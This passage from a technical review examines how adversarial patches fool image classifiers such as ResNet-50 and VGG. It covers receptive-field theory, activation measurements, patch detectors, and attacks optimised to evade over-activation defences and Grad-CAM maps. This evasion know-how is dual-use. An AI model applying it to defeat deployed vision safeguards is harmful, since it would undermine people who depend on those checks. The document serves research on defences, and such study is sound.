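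Luo and colleagues noticed that these counts follow the mathematics of a random walk. A path traced back from the feature moves one place left, one place right or not at all at each layer, so its end point is the sum of $n$ independent steps. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of such a sum approaches a Gaussian as $n$ grows. The variances of the steps add up, which gives a standard deviation of

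$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

The theoretical field is $n(k-1)+1$ pixels wide. For ten layers of width 3, the theoretical field is 21 pixels wide and $\sigma$ is 2.6 pixels. For forty layers, they are 81 and 5.2. Quadrupling the depth roughly quadruples the theoretical field but only doubles the effective one, so the effective field takes up a smaller share of the theoretical field as the network deepens.

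The same argument works forwards, which is the direction that matters for a patch. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) compares a single lit pixel to a drop of dye that spreads a little further at each layer. After $k$ layers with stride 1, the pixel's influence approaches a Gaussian whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{k}$.

### What the proof assumes

The Gaussian result is exact only for a network much simpler than a trained classifier. Luo and colleagues assume that every layer uses the same non-negative weights. For random weights, which can be negative, they track the variance of the derivative instead of the derivative itself, and assume only that the variance pattern is the same in every layer. To include rectification, they assume that whether a feature is zeroed is independent of the weights and of the gradients from later layers.

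The convergence also applies only to the overall shape, so individual pixels can depart from it. In trained ResNets, Kim and colleagues found that neighbouring pixels differed markedly in influence, in a checkerboard pattern. This happens because a filter of odd width that moves two positions at a time covers some pixels more often than others.

In simulated networks with stride 1, the theory's predictions were close to what Luo and colleagues measured. On logarithmic axes, the size of the effective field grew with depth at a slope of 0.56, where the square-root rule predicts 0.5. The ratio of the effective to the theoretical field had a slope of −0.43, against a predicted −0.5. They also report that downsampling enlarges the effective field and that shortcuts shrink it, and a ResNet has both.

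### What training does to the field

Training widens the effective field. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet with 16 blocks to label every part of street scenes. Its theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, but its effective field was about 100 pixels wide before training and almost 150 afterwards. A second ResNet, trained on CIFAR-10, had a theoretical field 74 pixels wide. Its effective field also grew with training but still did not fill the 32 by 32 image.

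Kim and colleagues measured the spread of influence in trained ImageNet networks that people use in practice. They averaged the channels at the central location of the last 7 by 7 map, computed how that average responded to each pixel, discarded negative responses, and averaged the rest over a test set of bird photographs. They fitted a Gaussian to the result. For ResNet-50, the Gaussian's standard deviation was 65 pixels horizontally and 62 vertically, and the fit explained about 95% of the variation.

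The square-root rule did not hold in these networks. The third column below shows the random-walk formula's results for the torchvision layouts. The calculation adds up each layer's variance, multiplied by the square of that layer's spacing, and ignores the shortcuts.

| Network | Theoretical field | Predicted $\sigma$ | Measured $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 427 | 51 | 65 by 62 |
| ResNet-101 | 971 | 74 | 60 by 61 |
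| ResNet-152 | 1,451 | 89 | 61 by 59 |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the theoretical field more than triples and the predicted width grows by about 75%, but the measured width does not grow. A plausible reason is that shortcuts let a signal bypass any block, so the extra blocks of a deeper ResNet need not spread it further. The task may also limit the effective field. *Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation* (2026) enlarged the filters of networks that trace blood vessels and found that the effective field largely stopped growing once larger filters no longer improved the results, even where the theoretical field was large enough to allow more growth.

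Downsampling spreads influence more than depth does in these networks. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) measured the effective field at the end of each ResNet-50 stage on 5,000 photographs and found that it widened by an average factor of 2.29 per stage. The grid spacing doubles from each stage to the next, and the random-walk sum gives a factor of about 2.1. So a patch's influence extends barely past its edges by the end of the first stage, and most of the spreading happens in the late stages, where one grid step spans 16 or 32 pixels.

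Newer convolutional networks have wider effective receptive fields. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) enlarged photographs to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and measured the smallest central rectangle containing a given share of the influence on the middle of the last feature map. In ResNet-101, half of the influence came from 3.2% of the image area and 99% from 22.4%. *FFNet* (2024) used the same method on ConvNeXt-B, a more recent network, and found that these shares came from 7.9% and 64.6% of the area. Wang and Xi (2025), in *UniConvNet*, also describe ResNet-101's field as small and close to Gaussian, and show that in some networks with very large filters, the field loses its Gaussian shape as it widens.

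These percentages make the fields sound smaller than they are. In an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, 3.2% of the area is a square about 183 pixels wide, and 7.9% is a square about 288 pixels wide. A standard photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would fit inside the second square and be about 41 pixels too wide for the first.

### From the width of the field to the reach of a patch

A standard deviation of about 64 pixels is two steps on the grid of ResNet-50's last map. If a patch's influence follows that Gaussian, it declines like this with distance from the patch:

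| Steps away on the 7 by 7 grid | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence relative to the peak | 100% | 88% | 61% | 32% | 14% | 4% | 1% |

Dividing the total influence over the map by its peak gives the equivalent number of fully affected locations. This is about 21 for a small patch at the centre and about 9 for one in a corner, because much of the corner patch's Gaussian falls outside the photograph. The average over all 49 positions is about 15, close to the roughly 16 implied by the bound of Yu and colleagues, who used their own measurement of 71 for the radius of ResNet-50's effective field.

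The difference between the centre and a corner may also help explain why Karmon and colleagues found that their patches did worse in the bottom right corner than elsewhere. However, they attacked Inception v3, whose effective receptive field could be different.

Even on the narrower measure, a patch covering a few percent of the pixels can appreciably affect about a third of the map. In the worked example, a patch with full control of 16 locations needed a local lead only about twice the banana's usual lead. The late layers thus make the attack easier by spreading the patch's influence across the map before averaging begins.

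However, the effective field is an uncertain guide to a patch's influence. It averages over ordinary photographs, and Kim and colleagues note that the response map for a single image is sparse and varies from image to image. It also describes the effect of a very small change to a pixel. A patch changes its pixels drastically, which can switch rectified features on or off and open paths that were closed in the clean photograph. Xiang and Mittal cite attacks on object detectors in which a patch far from an object made the detector miss it, so an optimised pattern can sometimes have an effect far from where it is placed.

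A patch can change the feature vector at any location in ResNet-50's last feature map, even the corner furthest from the patch, if we consider only the theoretical receptive field. Based on the effective receptive field, however, the change should peak over the patch and fade within a few steps, leaving the far side of the map almost the same as for the clean photograph.

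## What activations look like when a patch is present

In ResNet-50's last feature map, Xiang and colleagues counted the locations at which a patch produces a wrong class, and Yu and colleagues measured how long the feature vectors become. Together, these results can be used to estimate how much of a patch's success comes from unusually large activations and how much from the number of locations it affects.

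### How many locations a patch turns

The local prediction at each location is the class with the highest local logit. Xiang and colleagues recorded these predictions for 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with and without a patch covering 3% of the pixels. They did the same for CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a subset of ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart.

They used Karmon and colleagues' attack without a target class, so any wrong label counted as a success. For each image, they optimised a patch at five random positions for 500 steps each and kept the best result. Attacking with a universal sticker is harder, so these figures describe a strong attack.

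| | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong local predictions, clean | 59.9% | 15.3% | 27.0% |
| Wrong local predictions, patched | 84.4% | 56.4% | 67.0% |
| Increase in percentage points | 24.5 | 41.1 | 40.0 |
| Wrong final predictions, patched | 99.9% | 99.1% | 95.5% |

A standard ResNet-50 labels about 76% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, even though most local predictions are wrong. Many locations cover mostly background, and their errors are probably weak and scattered over hundreds of classes, so they largely cancel in the average. The patch adds wrong predictions at only about 12 of the 49 locations, yet the final label is almost always wrong. The errors a patch causes must therefore be stronger than ordinary errors, favor the same class more often, or both.

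The ImageNette figures suggest that how strongly each location favours a class matters. With the patch present, an average of about 21 of the 49 locations still favour the correct class, and about 20 have switched to a wrong one. Even if all 20 favoured the same wrong class, the two classes would get roughly equal votes. Yet the network mislabelled 99.1% of the images, so the newly wrong locations probably outweigh the correct ones. The location counts are averages, and individual images may differ a good deal from them.

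Xiang and colleagues also plotted the local logits for the true class and for the wrong class that the attack promoted. The wrong class had extremely large values on all three datasets. However, the ImageNet histogram omits every value below 20 and pools all the photographs, so readers cannot tell from it whether a typical patch produces such values at two locations or at twenty.

### How long the feature vectors become

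Yu and colleagues placed universal patches covering 5% of the image at random positions in ImageNet photographs. They recorded the length of the longest feature vector in ResNet-50's last map and found that a clear margin separated the lengths for clean and patched photographs. The change caused by the patch was largest at the patch and decayed roughly like a Gaussian, as the theory of effective receptive fields predicts.

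They summarised the effect with the ratio from their derivation, $R$, which is the largest change in any feature vector divided by the average length of the clean vectors. $R$ rises with depth. Because $R$ measures only the change, the last column below converts it into a range for the length of the patched vector itself.

| Position in ResNet-50 | Average $R$ | Implied length of the patched vector, relative to the clean average |
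|---|---|---|
| End of first stage | 1.05 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| End of second stage | 1.80 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| End of third stage | 2.98 | 2.8 to 4.0 |
| End of fourth stage | 3.39 | 3.2 to 4.4 |

The conversion assumes that the clean vector at the patch's position had average length. Because rectified features cannot be negative, two feature vectors are at most 90 degrees apart. The patched vector's length is therefore between $\sqrt{R^2-1}$ and $R+1$.

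By the same geometry, replacing one ordinary texture with another of the same feature length can change the feature vector by up to 1.41 times that length. An $R$ of 1.05 at the end of the first stage is therefore not evidence of unusual activation. By the last stage, the feature vector at the patch is at least three times as long as an ordinary one.

Part of the rise may come from how Yu and colleagues measured it. Because shallow feature maps are finer and less smooth, they used the average change at the patch's centre for those maps instead of the largest change, and the average can only be smaller.

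In the last map, the average ratio of 3.39 is about one and a half times the derived bound of 2.2. Some excess is expected because the attack keeps raising the target's score after the label has changed, and because real feature vectors are less well aligned with the class weights than the derivation assumes.

Activation maps can make the imbalance look larger than it is. In *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026) attacked networks that match images of the same person and found that nearly all the activation in the last feature layer was at the patch, not on the rest of the face. Their maps show the squared length of the feature vector (the sum of its squared channel values), so a vector 3.5 times as long as its neighbours appears about 12 times as bright.

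### Can one location outweigh the other 48?

The measured lengths can be put into Yu and colleagues' condition for a successful patch. Suppose that $k$ locations each change by $R$ times the average clean length, and the others do not change. With the same simplifications as before, the patch wins if

$$R \cdot k \cdot A > 49, \qquad A = \frac{\cos(d,w_a)-\cos(d,w_t)}{\cos(f,w_t)}$$

Here $A$ is a ratio. Its numerator measures how well the patch's change points towards the target class $a$ and away from the original class $t$. Its denominator measures how well the clean feature vectors point towards $t$. The table gives the value of $A$ that the patch needs.

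| Locations sharing the change, $k$ | $A$ needed at the measured $R$ of 3.39 | $A$ needed if $R$ were 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5 | 49 |
| 9 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| 15 | 0.96 | 3.3 |
| 21 | 0.69 | 2.3 |

A single location is very unlikely to be enough. Under Yu and colleagues' assumptions, the numerator of $A$ cannot exceed about 1.41, so $A$ could reach 14.5 only if the clean feature vectors had an average cosine below 0.1 to their own class. If the clean vectors were perfectly aligned, as the derivation assumes, one location would need to change by 34.6 times the average length, about ten times what Yu and colleagues measured.

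Spread accounts for most of the difference. It contributes a factor of about 15 to the product, while length contributes about 3.4. Kim and colleagues' Gaussian implies about 15 fully affected locations. With that many, the patch needs to be only about as well aligned with its target class as the clean photograph is with its own.

The required alignment is plausible because an attacker optimises the patch to point towards one class, whereas a clean photograph includes background that points towards no particular class. Xiang and colleagues' finding that only about 40% of locations in clean photographs favoured the correct class supports this. But the published ratios describe lengths, not cosines, so the value of $A$ remains unknown.

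The two sets of measurements are also consistent. If the change in the feature vector peaks at 3.4 times the average length of a clean vector and falls off with Kim and colleagues' Gaussian, it is about 2.1 times that length at two grid steps from the patch, 1.1 at three and 0.5 at four. So within three steps, the change is larger than the average clean vector, which is enough to change many local predictions. For a patch at a random position, about 19 of the 49 locations lie within three steps. Xiang and colleagues found that the patch made the local prediction newly wrong at about 20 locations on ImageNette and 12 on ImageNet, where many were already wrong without the patch.

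The agreement is approximate, because the two groups used different patches and the Gaussian comes from ordinary photographs. It still counts against both simple explanations, because the measured vectors are too short for one location to decide the label and the change is too uneven for the patch's reach alone to explain the result. In ResNet-50, averaging and wide receptive fields appear to produce the result together.

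### Signs of the patch in early layers

*LanCe* (2019), a defence against physical attacks, gave an early account of abnormal activation. It used activation maximisation, which searches for the input pattern that most strongly activates a chosen neuron. Three patterns without recognisable content had an average activation of 110, compared with 3.5 for three comparison patterns. This illustrates the effect, but six patterns are too few to estimate its size reliably.

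In a larger study, *ScaleCert*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2021) found traces of the patch in the first layer. They ran ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with and without a universal toaster patch. At each location of the first feature map, they summed all the channels, then marked the 200 locations with the highest totals, under 2% of the 112 by 112 grid. The marked locations formed a single cluster in about 75% of the patched photographs and more than three clusters in more than 75% of the clean ones.

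This is consistent with the ratio of only 1.05 that Yu and colleagues found a few layers later, because a location can rank among the top 200 without being several times as active as the average. A first-layer filter also covers only 7 by 7 pixels, so any small, high-contrast object would produce a cluster of responses.

Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, added one, two or four patches to 3,334 ImageNet photographs. For each feature map, they counted the locations whose activation reached a given fraction of the map's maximum, and they varied that fraction instead of using a fixed cut-off such as the top 200. The curves of count against fraction had different shapes for clean and patched photographs, regardless of the number of patches.

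The next step was a detector trained on these counts and on measures of how the active locations cluster. For single patches on ImageNet, it was right in 96.66% of cases when the patch had changed ResNet-50's label and in 96.35% when it had not. The early pattern thus indicates that a patch is present but gives almost no information about whether it will succeed. Strong early activation may be necessary for an attack to succeed, but it is not sufficient.

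A harmful patch seems to become distinguishable in later layers. In *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis*, Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022) compared layers in networks for two other tasks, object detection and semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. They standardized each channel's activations using its mean and standard deviation on clean images, then smoothed the result so that only connected regions stood out.

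Rossolini and colleagues found that early layers outlined the patch precisely but also highlighted harmless regions. In deeper layers the patch's activation grew, while the harmless regions had little effect. Yu and colleagues' ratios do not compare the patch with harmless regions, and a colourful but harmless sticker might also lengthen some feature vectors. Rossolini and colleagues say they do not know why some layers are more affected than others.

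Han and colleagues, by contrast, argue that deep layers are a poor place to detect patches, because clean photographs also have concentrated regions of evidence there. Both observations can be true, since an ordinary object produces a peak in the deep layers and the patch has to produce a larger or better aligned one.

### When attackers avoid large activations

A patch could in principle win without an unusually large change, as the last column of the alignment table shows. With 15 locations and $R$ equal to 1, its change would have to be 3.3 times as well aligned as the clean evidence. Several groups have added a penalty to the attack to test whether it can succeed without large activations.

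Han and colleagues had the attacker minimise

$$-\log \Pr(\text{toaster}) + \alpha \sum (w_0 * x_p)$$

where $x_p$ is the patched image, $w_0$ holds the first layer's filters and $*$ is convolution. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the attacker cares about low activation. When they raised it from 0 to 0.01, the attack's success rate dropped to 7.9%, while the detection rate fell only to 82.1%. An attacker could not have both a successful patch and a quiet first layer.

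The penalty is crude, however. It sums filter outputs before rectification, so negative outputs can offset positive ones. It also applies to the first layer, which every signal from the patch must pass through, so a strong penalty may weaken all of those signals, including the useful ones.

Rossolini and colleagues optimised patches to damage a network's predictions, with a penalty for over-activation inside the network, and varied the balance between the two. They measured damage by the overlap between predicted and true regions, scored from 0 to 1. Without the penalty, their largest patch reduced the score of DDRNet, a network that segments street scenes, from 0.778 to 0.532, while a random patch of the same size reduced it only to 0.761. As they gave more weight to low activation, the patches lost their effect.

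Researchers who built a defence that masks over-activated regions attacked it with full knowledge of how it works. Patches that escaped detection altogether no longer did any damage. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) likewise concludes that such adaptive attacks on this defence are ineffective, because suppressing over-activation inherently weakens a patch.

That re-evaluation also covers a defence that looks for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Attackers get past it more easily by adding a smoothness term to their objective, so an extra term does not make every patch attack fail. A patch attack can succeed without rough pixels much more easily than without large activations.

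Byrd Victorica and colleagues provide weaker support, because they penalised their patch detector's score rather than activation size. They trained patches to hide people from YOLOv2, an object detector, using five patches at each of seven penalty weights. Once the patches began to evade the patch detector, their effectiveness fell faster than the detection rate.

These results agree, but an optimiser may fail to find a patch that works without large activations even if one exists. Of these studies, only Han and colleagues' tested an image classifier, and it penalised activations in the first layer, whereas the argument about averaging concerns the last. Yu and colleagues' defence comes closer to a direct test because it limits feature vectors to about the average length at several depths, and patches optimised against it still change some labels. Patches can therefore fool ResNet-50 without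 long feature vectors, but they succeed much less often.

In other tasks, a patch can work by reducing activation. *AdvSerial* (2026) compares 525 images containing a pattern that hides pedestrians from a detector with 525 images without it. The pattern weakened the features specific to people in the middle and late layers. Detection confidences were mostly above 0.8 in clean images and ranged from 0 to 0.6 in images with the pattern. To hide a person, an attacker only has to lower a detection score below a threshold. Large activations have a more obvious role in making a classifier output "toaster", because the attacker has to raise that class's score above all the others.

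### What these measurements cannot establish

Attacks without a patch can also produce high activity. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) examined attacks that spread small changes over the whole image. It used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the last stage of ResNet-18, an attack that refined its changes over many steps activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images did, while a simpler attack activated only 1.02 times as many. These figures are counts of features, not lengths of feature vectors, but they suggest that heightened late activity accompanies strong attacks in general. Only patches seem to concentrate that activity in one area.

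A large activation at the patch does not prove that the activation's size caused the wrong label. Optimising a patch simultaneously changes the length of the feature vectors, their direction and the number of locations affected. The extra length could let the patch outweigh other locations in the average, or it could be a by-product of driving many channels towards the target class. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) notes that its own measurements in ResNet-50 "alone do not isolate the cause", and adds an intervention to test whether the output depends on the activations.

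Covering the patch is also an intervention, but a less precise one. Han and colleagues added a patch that took up 5% of the pixels to photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, which cut accuracy to 14.0%. When they located the patch and covered it, accuracy rose to 85.8%. This confirms that the patch causes the errors, but it cannot separate the effects of length, direction and spread, because covering the patch removes all three.

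A more selective approach changes one part of the internal response and leaves the image unchanged. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) does this in models that control robots. It adds and removes a patch to find an internal feature that changes with it, then suppresses that feature whenever a detector finds a patch.

A comparable experiment on ResNet-50 could isolate the effect of length by shortening the feature vectors near the patch without changing their direction. Another could isolate the effect of spread by copying feature vectors from the patched image's feature map into the clean image's, starting at the patch's location and moving outwards, and recording how many it takes to change the label.

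## Do attribution maps point at the patch?

An attribution map is a heatmap meant to show which regions of an image a prediction depends on. Making one is a quicker way to look for a patch's influence than editing feature vectors inside the network. These maps are usually hard to check because, as *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out, annotators can mark where an object is but not which evidence a network used. But an adversarial patch changes only the pixels it covers, so those pixels must have caused the new label, and researchers can check whether a map highlights them.

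### Three kinds of map

The simplest map is the input gradient:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x}$$

A gradient map gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the logit of class $c$ would change if that pixel changed slightly. A single map looks speckled, so *Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023), a defence against patches, uses SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their gradients.

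Grad-CAM, introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), works on a feature map instead of on pixels. If $f_{i,j,k}$ is the value of channel $k$ at location $(i,j)$ and $n$ is the number of locations, then

$$\alpha_{c,k} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial f_{i,j,k}} \qquad G_{i,j} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_{c,k}\, f_{i,j,k}\Big)$$

The weight $\alpha_{c,k}$ is the average effect of channel $k$ on the logit of class $c$. At each location, $G$ is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative sums set to zero. Software then rescales $G$ and stretches it over the photograph.

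To make an occlusion map, the researcher covers a small square of the image, records how far the class score falls, then moves the square and repeats. The fall at each position sets the map's brightness there, so the method does not use gradients.

These maps agree only loosely. On 2,510 photographs, *Grad-CAM* reports a rank correlation of 0.254 between its maps and occlusion maps, where 1 would mean an identical ranking of regions. The correlation with occlusion maps was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient.

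### Contribution and sensitivity

In ResNet-50, an image's logit is the mean of its 49 local logits plus a bias. The derivative of that logit with respect to $f_{i,j,k}$ is therefore $w_{c,k}/49$ at every location. Averaging 49 identical numbers changes nothing, so $\alpha_{c,k}$ is also $w_{c,k}/49$, and Grad-CAM on the last feature map becomes

$$G_{i,j} = \frac{1}{49}\max(0,\ w_c \cdot f_{i,j})$$

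This is the positive part of the local logit, up to scale. Draelos and Carin (2020) proved in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that Grad-CAM reduces in this way to the heatmaps of Zhou and colleagues whenever a network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, as ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets do. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) extends the result to a network that applies tanh after the linear layer.

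In these networks, a location's brightness in the attribution map is its contribution to the logit. The gradient at the same layer, by contrast, is $w_c/49$ at every location, whether it shows a patch or empty sky, because adding the same small change to any of the 49 feature vectors has the same effect on their mean.

Contribution and sensitivity can also differ for individual pixels. Suppose that raising a pixel's value from 0 to 0.5 increases the toaster logit by ten points, and raising it further has no effect. At a value of 0.9, the pixel's gradient is zero, so an input-gradient map shows it as dark, even though blacking it out would lower the logit by ten points.

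A Grad-CAM map for "toaster" is easy to misread, even where Grad-CAM measures contribution exactly. The map covers only the toaster logit, but a patch can also change the prediction by lowering the banana logit. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) notes that the feature map may still hold evidence for the right class. Rescaling removes the absolute size of the map's values, so an ordinary photograph of a toaster also produces a bright spot. A patch can change local logits at locations it doesn't cover, so a patch in a corner can produce a bright spot in the middle of the map.

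### Grad-CAM on networks like VGG16

VGG16 has separate weights for each location after its last feature map, and Grad-CAM averages over them. For example, if a single channel has the value 10 at two locations, and the next layer multiplies one value by 2 and the other by 0, the locations contribute 20 and 0. The average weight is 1, so Grad-CAM gives both locations a brightness of 10.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network in which this error is easy to see. They trained a variant of VGG16 on ImageNet and permanently zeroed the weights that connect the lower part of its last feature map to the first fully connected layer. As a result, the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect the output. The network still classified 66.5% of photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% without this change.

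They then tested it on two sets of 100 images, each showing one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blocked strip. Grad-CAM wrongly highlighted the blocked strip, where the norm of the map was about 22% of its norm over the whole image. Six other methods of the same family did the same, with figures between 18.5% and 55.8%.

The exception was HiResCAM, which scored exactly 0. It multiplies each feature by its own gradient before adding up the channels, so a location with zero weights stays dark on the map. Draelos and Carin, who devised it, proved that it shows the true contributions in any network with a single fully connected layer. They give no such guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG16, which has three. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the whole family of CAM methods as relying on heuristics for networks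 of this type.

### Patches trained to stay dark

Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, asked whether an attacker could change the label without lighting up the map. They placed a 64 by 64 pixel patch, 8.2% of the image, in a corner where it would not cover the main object, and fitted it to each photograph separately. The attacker minimised

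$$\ell(\tilde{x};\,t) + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{patch}} \hat{G}_{i,j}$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the patched image, $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss for the target class $t$, and $\hat{G}$ is the target's Grad-CAM map, scaled to sum to one. The second term is the share of the heatmap that falls on the patch, which they call the energy ratio. A perfectly even heatmap would have a ratio of 8.2%.

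In their main experiment, they attacked VGG19-BN, a nineteen-layer relative of VGG16, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, with a random target class for each. They repeated it on 5,000 photographs for two networks that end in average pooling, and on GAIN, a VGG19 trained with object outlines to improve its Grad-CAM maps.

| Network | Target reached, ordinary patch | Energy on patch | Target reached, hidden patch | Energy on patch |
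|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19-BN | 99.98% | 76.26% | 77.88% | 6.80% |
| ResNet-34 | 100.0% | 61.9% | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.9% | 71.3% | 93.6% | 5.3% |
| GAIN | 94.34% | 37.90% | 94.70% | 3.2% |

Hiding the patch from the attribution map lowered the success rate of targeted attacks by about 22 percentage points on VGG19-BN and by much less on the other networks. It did not lower the success rate of untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts. On VGG19-BN, ordinary untargeted patches left 0.06% of labels unchanged and held 50.87% of the map's energy, while hidden ones left 0.05% unchanged and held 2.61%.

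A dark hole in the heatmap could reveal the patch, so Subramanya and colleagues also trained patches in the top left corner of the image to brighten the top right of the heatmap. These patches made the classifier predict the target class on 83.5% of images. The top left held 14.99% of the heatmap's energy and the top right held 7.57%, close to what it would hold if the energy were spread evenly.

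Attribution maps barely highlighted some patches, even though nobody had tried to hide them. Subramanya and colleagues made one ordinary universal patch against GAIN for each of 20 classes. The maps highlighted most of them strongly, but the "bus" patch contained 0.0% of the map's energy and still caused the target prediction on 92.6% of images. The "potted plant" patch contained 1.1% and succeeded on 98.7%.

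The patches hidden from Grad-CAM were also harder to see on occlusion maps, although the attacker had not trained against those maps. On GAIN, the share of an occlusion map's energy that fell on the patch dropped from 80.44% to 31.59%. That is still nearly four times the patch's share of the area, so occlusion still pointed at the patch, but less clearly. Subramanya and colleagues cite an occlusion method whose occluder is 11 by 11 pixels, about 3% of the patch's area. Covering so little may leave most of the patch's effect in place.

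Subramanya and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM does not reliably show the cause of a prediction. For the VGG networks, this could be because Grad-CAM averages the weights. Averaging can't explain the problem in ResNet-34, where Grad-CAM, applied as usual to the last feature map, gives the exact positive contributions of the map's locations. There, the error comes from mapping those locations back to pixels.

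A 64-pixel patch in the corner covers exactly 4 of the 49 locations. If we ignore the blur from stretching the map, the ordinary patch's energy of 61.9% means that each of those four supplied about 18 times as much positive evidence for the target as the average location elsewhere. With the hidden patch, the four locations supplied only an even share, and about 92% of the evidence came from the other 45. The pixels responsible were all in the corner, but their effect on the target's score came mostly through locations outside it. This is possible because ResNet-34's receptive field is 899 pixels wide, by the calculation used earlier for ResNet-50.

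Ordinary patches win by concentrating the target class's evidence in a few extreme locations, but an attacker who avoids doing so can still reach the target on about 90% of images. This is consistent with the finding that attacks weaken when they must keep activations low, because the penalty here limits only the patch's share of the target's evidence. The feature vectors under a hidden patch could still be long, provided they do not point towards the target class. The patches were also large and fitted to single images, which gives the attacker more freedom than a universal sticker would.

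### Is the patch "salient"?

Brown and colleagues believed their patch works because it is "much more salient than objects in the real world". They measured how often the patch succeeded, but not how salient it was.

Karmon and colleagues disputed the claim after trying to repair patched images. They computed how each pixel should change to raise the score of the original class, changed the entire image slightly in that direction, and repeated this until the network predicted the original label again. They then added up the absolute changes at each pixel. In a second version, they lowered the score of the target class instead.

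In a photograph of a killer whale that the network had labelled "baseball", the patch changed a good deal, but so did the whale's body. In a photograph of a sports car labelled "iPod" with 98% confidence, moving the image towards "sports car" altered the front of the car and its surroundings but left the patch almost unchanged. Moving the image away from "iPod" hardly changed the patch either.

To see how common this was, Karmon and colleagues repaired 2,800 images that had a patch in the bottom right corner. In each image, they found the 42 by 42 pixel window that the repair had changed most, judged either by its largest single change or by its total change. With unrestricted pixel values, that window overlapped the patch in 0.13% to 0.5% of cases. With valid colours, it overlapped the patch in 0.6% to 0.7% of cases by largest change and 5.2% to 5.4% by total change.

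A randomly placed window would overlap a patch in the extreme corner about 2.7% of the time, so most of these figures are below chance. But chance is a poor baseline here, because photographers tend to put objects near the centre and a repair that concentrated on the main object would rarely touch the corner. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) argues that researchers should compare attribution maps with the best trivial alternative instead of a random map.

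The repair test also identifies which pixels to change to correct the prediction, and these need not be the pixels that caused it. Restoring the label "killer whale" requires more evidence for a whale, and the best place to add it is on the whale. Lowering the "baseball" score is a fairer test, but it still finds the pixels where small changes lower the score fastest, and the unpatched part of the image has about fifty times as many pixels as the patch. An attacker keeps adjusting a patch for as long as small changes help, which may leave its pixels at values where further small changes have little effect on the score.

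Gradients sometimes do find the patch. Chen and colleagues located patches with SmoothGrad on ResNet-50. They averaged the map over neighbourhoods 51 pixels wide, so that a single bright pixel elsewhere would not mislead them, and drew a box covering about 20% of the image around the brightest point. They then pasted the contents of the box into two other photographs, and counted the image as attacked only if the network gave both the label it had given the original. A box that missed the patch would seldom pass this test. The method identified 93.37% of ImageNet photographs with patches covering 5% of the pixels and 99.74% of those with patches covering 7%.

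These results could disagree for several reasons. Chen and colleagues used larger patches, a different network, and heavy smoothing that favours dense clusters of high gradients. They also measured the gradient once, around the patched image, while Karmon and colleagues accumulated changes along a path that led away from it. Neither group varied these factors one at a time.

Other work is closer to Chen and colleagues' experience. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) reports that saliency often clusters around a localised attack. It describes a defence from Hayes's *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking* (2018) that uses a saliency map to find and mask the altered region. Hayes also presented attacks that get past such defences. In *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (2021), Kotyan and Vargas changed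 a few pixels of CIFAR-10 images and found that a ResNet's Grad-CAM maps sometimes shifted towards the altered pixels and sometimes away from them. The map for the wrong class changed much more than the map for the right one, but they judged this by eye from example images.

Hiding a patch from smoothed gradients seems harder than hiding it from Grad-CAM. When Chen and colleagues trained universal patches to have small gradients, the attack's success fell from 99% to 4.9% on average over four datasets. They argue that a patch cannot lose its influence on the map without losing its influence on the label. But computing one patch took about 18 days, even after they cut the training set to 200 images and the noisy copies from 50 to 5, so an attacker with more computing power might do better.

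Brown and colleagues and Karmon and colleagues therefore use "salient" in different senses. Brown and colleagues mean that the patch contributes more to the predicted label than anything else in the image. Karmon and colleagues measured sensitivity, or where small changes would best restore the old label. A patch can contribute the most and still score low on sensitivity, so the test by Karmon and colleagues does not refute the original claim. It also does not show that removing the patch would have little effect on the network's output.

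The ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 results partly support Brown and colleagues' claim, as they meant it. An ordinary patch covering 8.2% of the image supplied well over half of the positive evidence for its class. But Subramanya and colleagues did not measure how much a real object of the same size would supply, so the comparison with real objects is untested. Their hidden patches also show that a patch can determine the label without being the brightest region of the map.

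### Recent tests of attribution maps

Work from 2026 supports cautious use of these maps on convolutional networks. In a common check called the deletion test, researchers remove pixels in order from the brightest on the map to the dimmest and plot the probability of the predicted class. The area under the curve is small if the map highlights the pixels that matter to the prediction.

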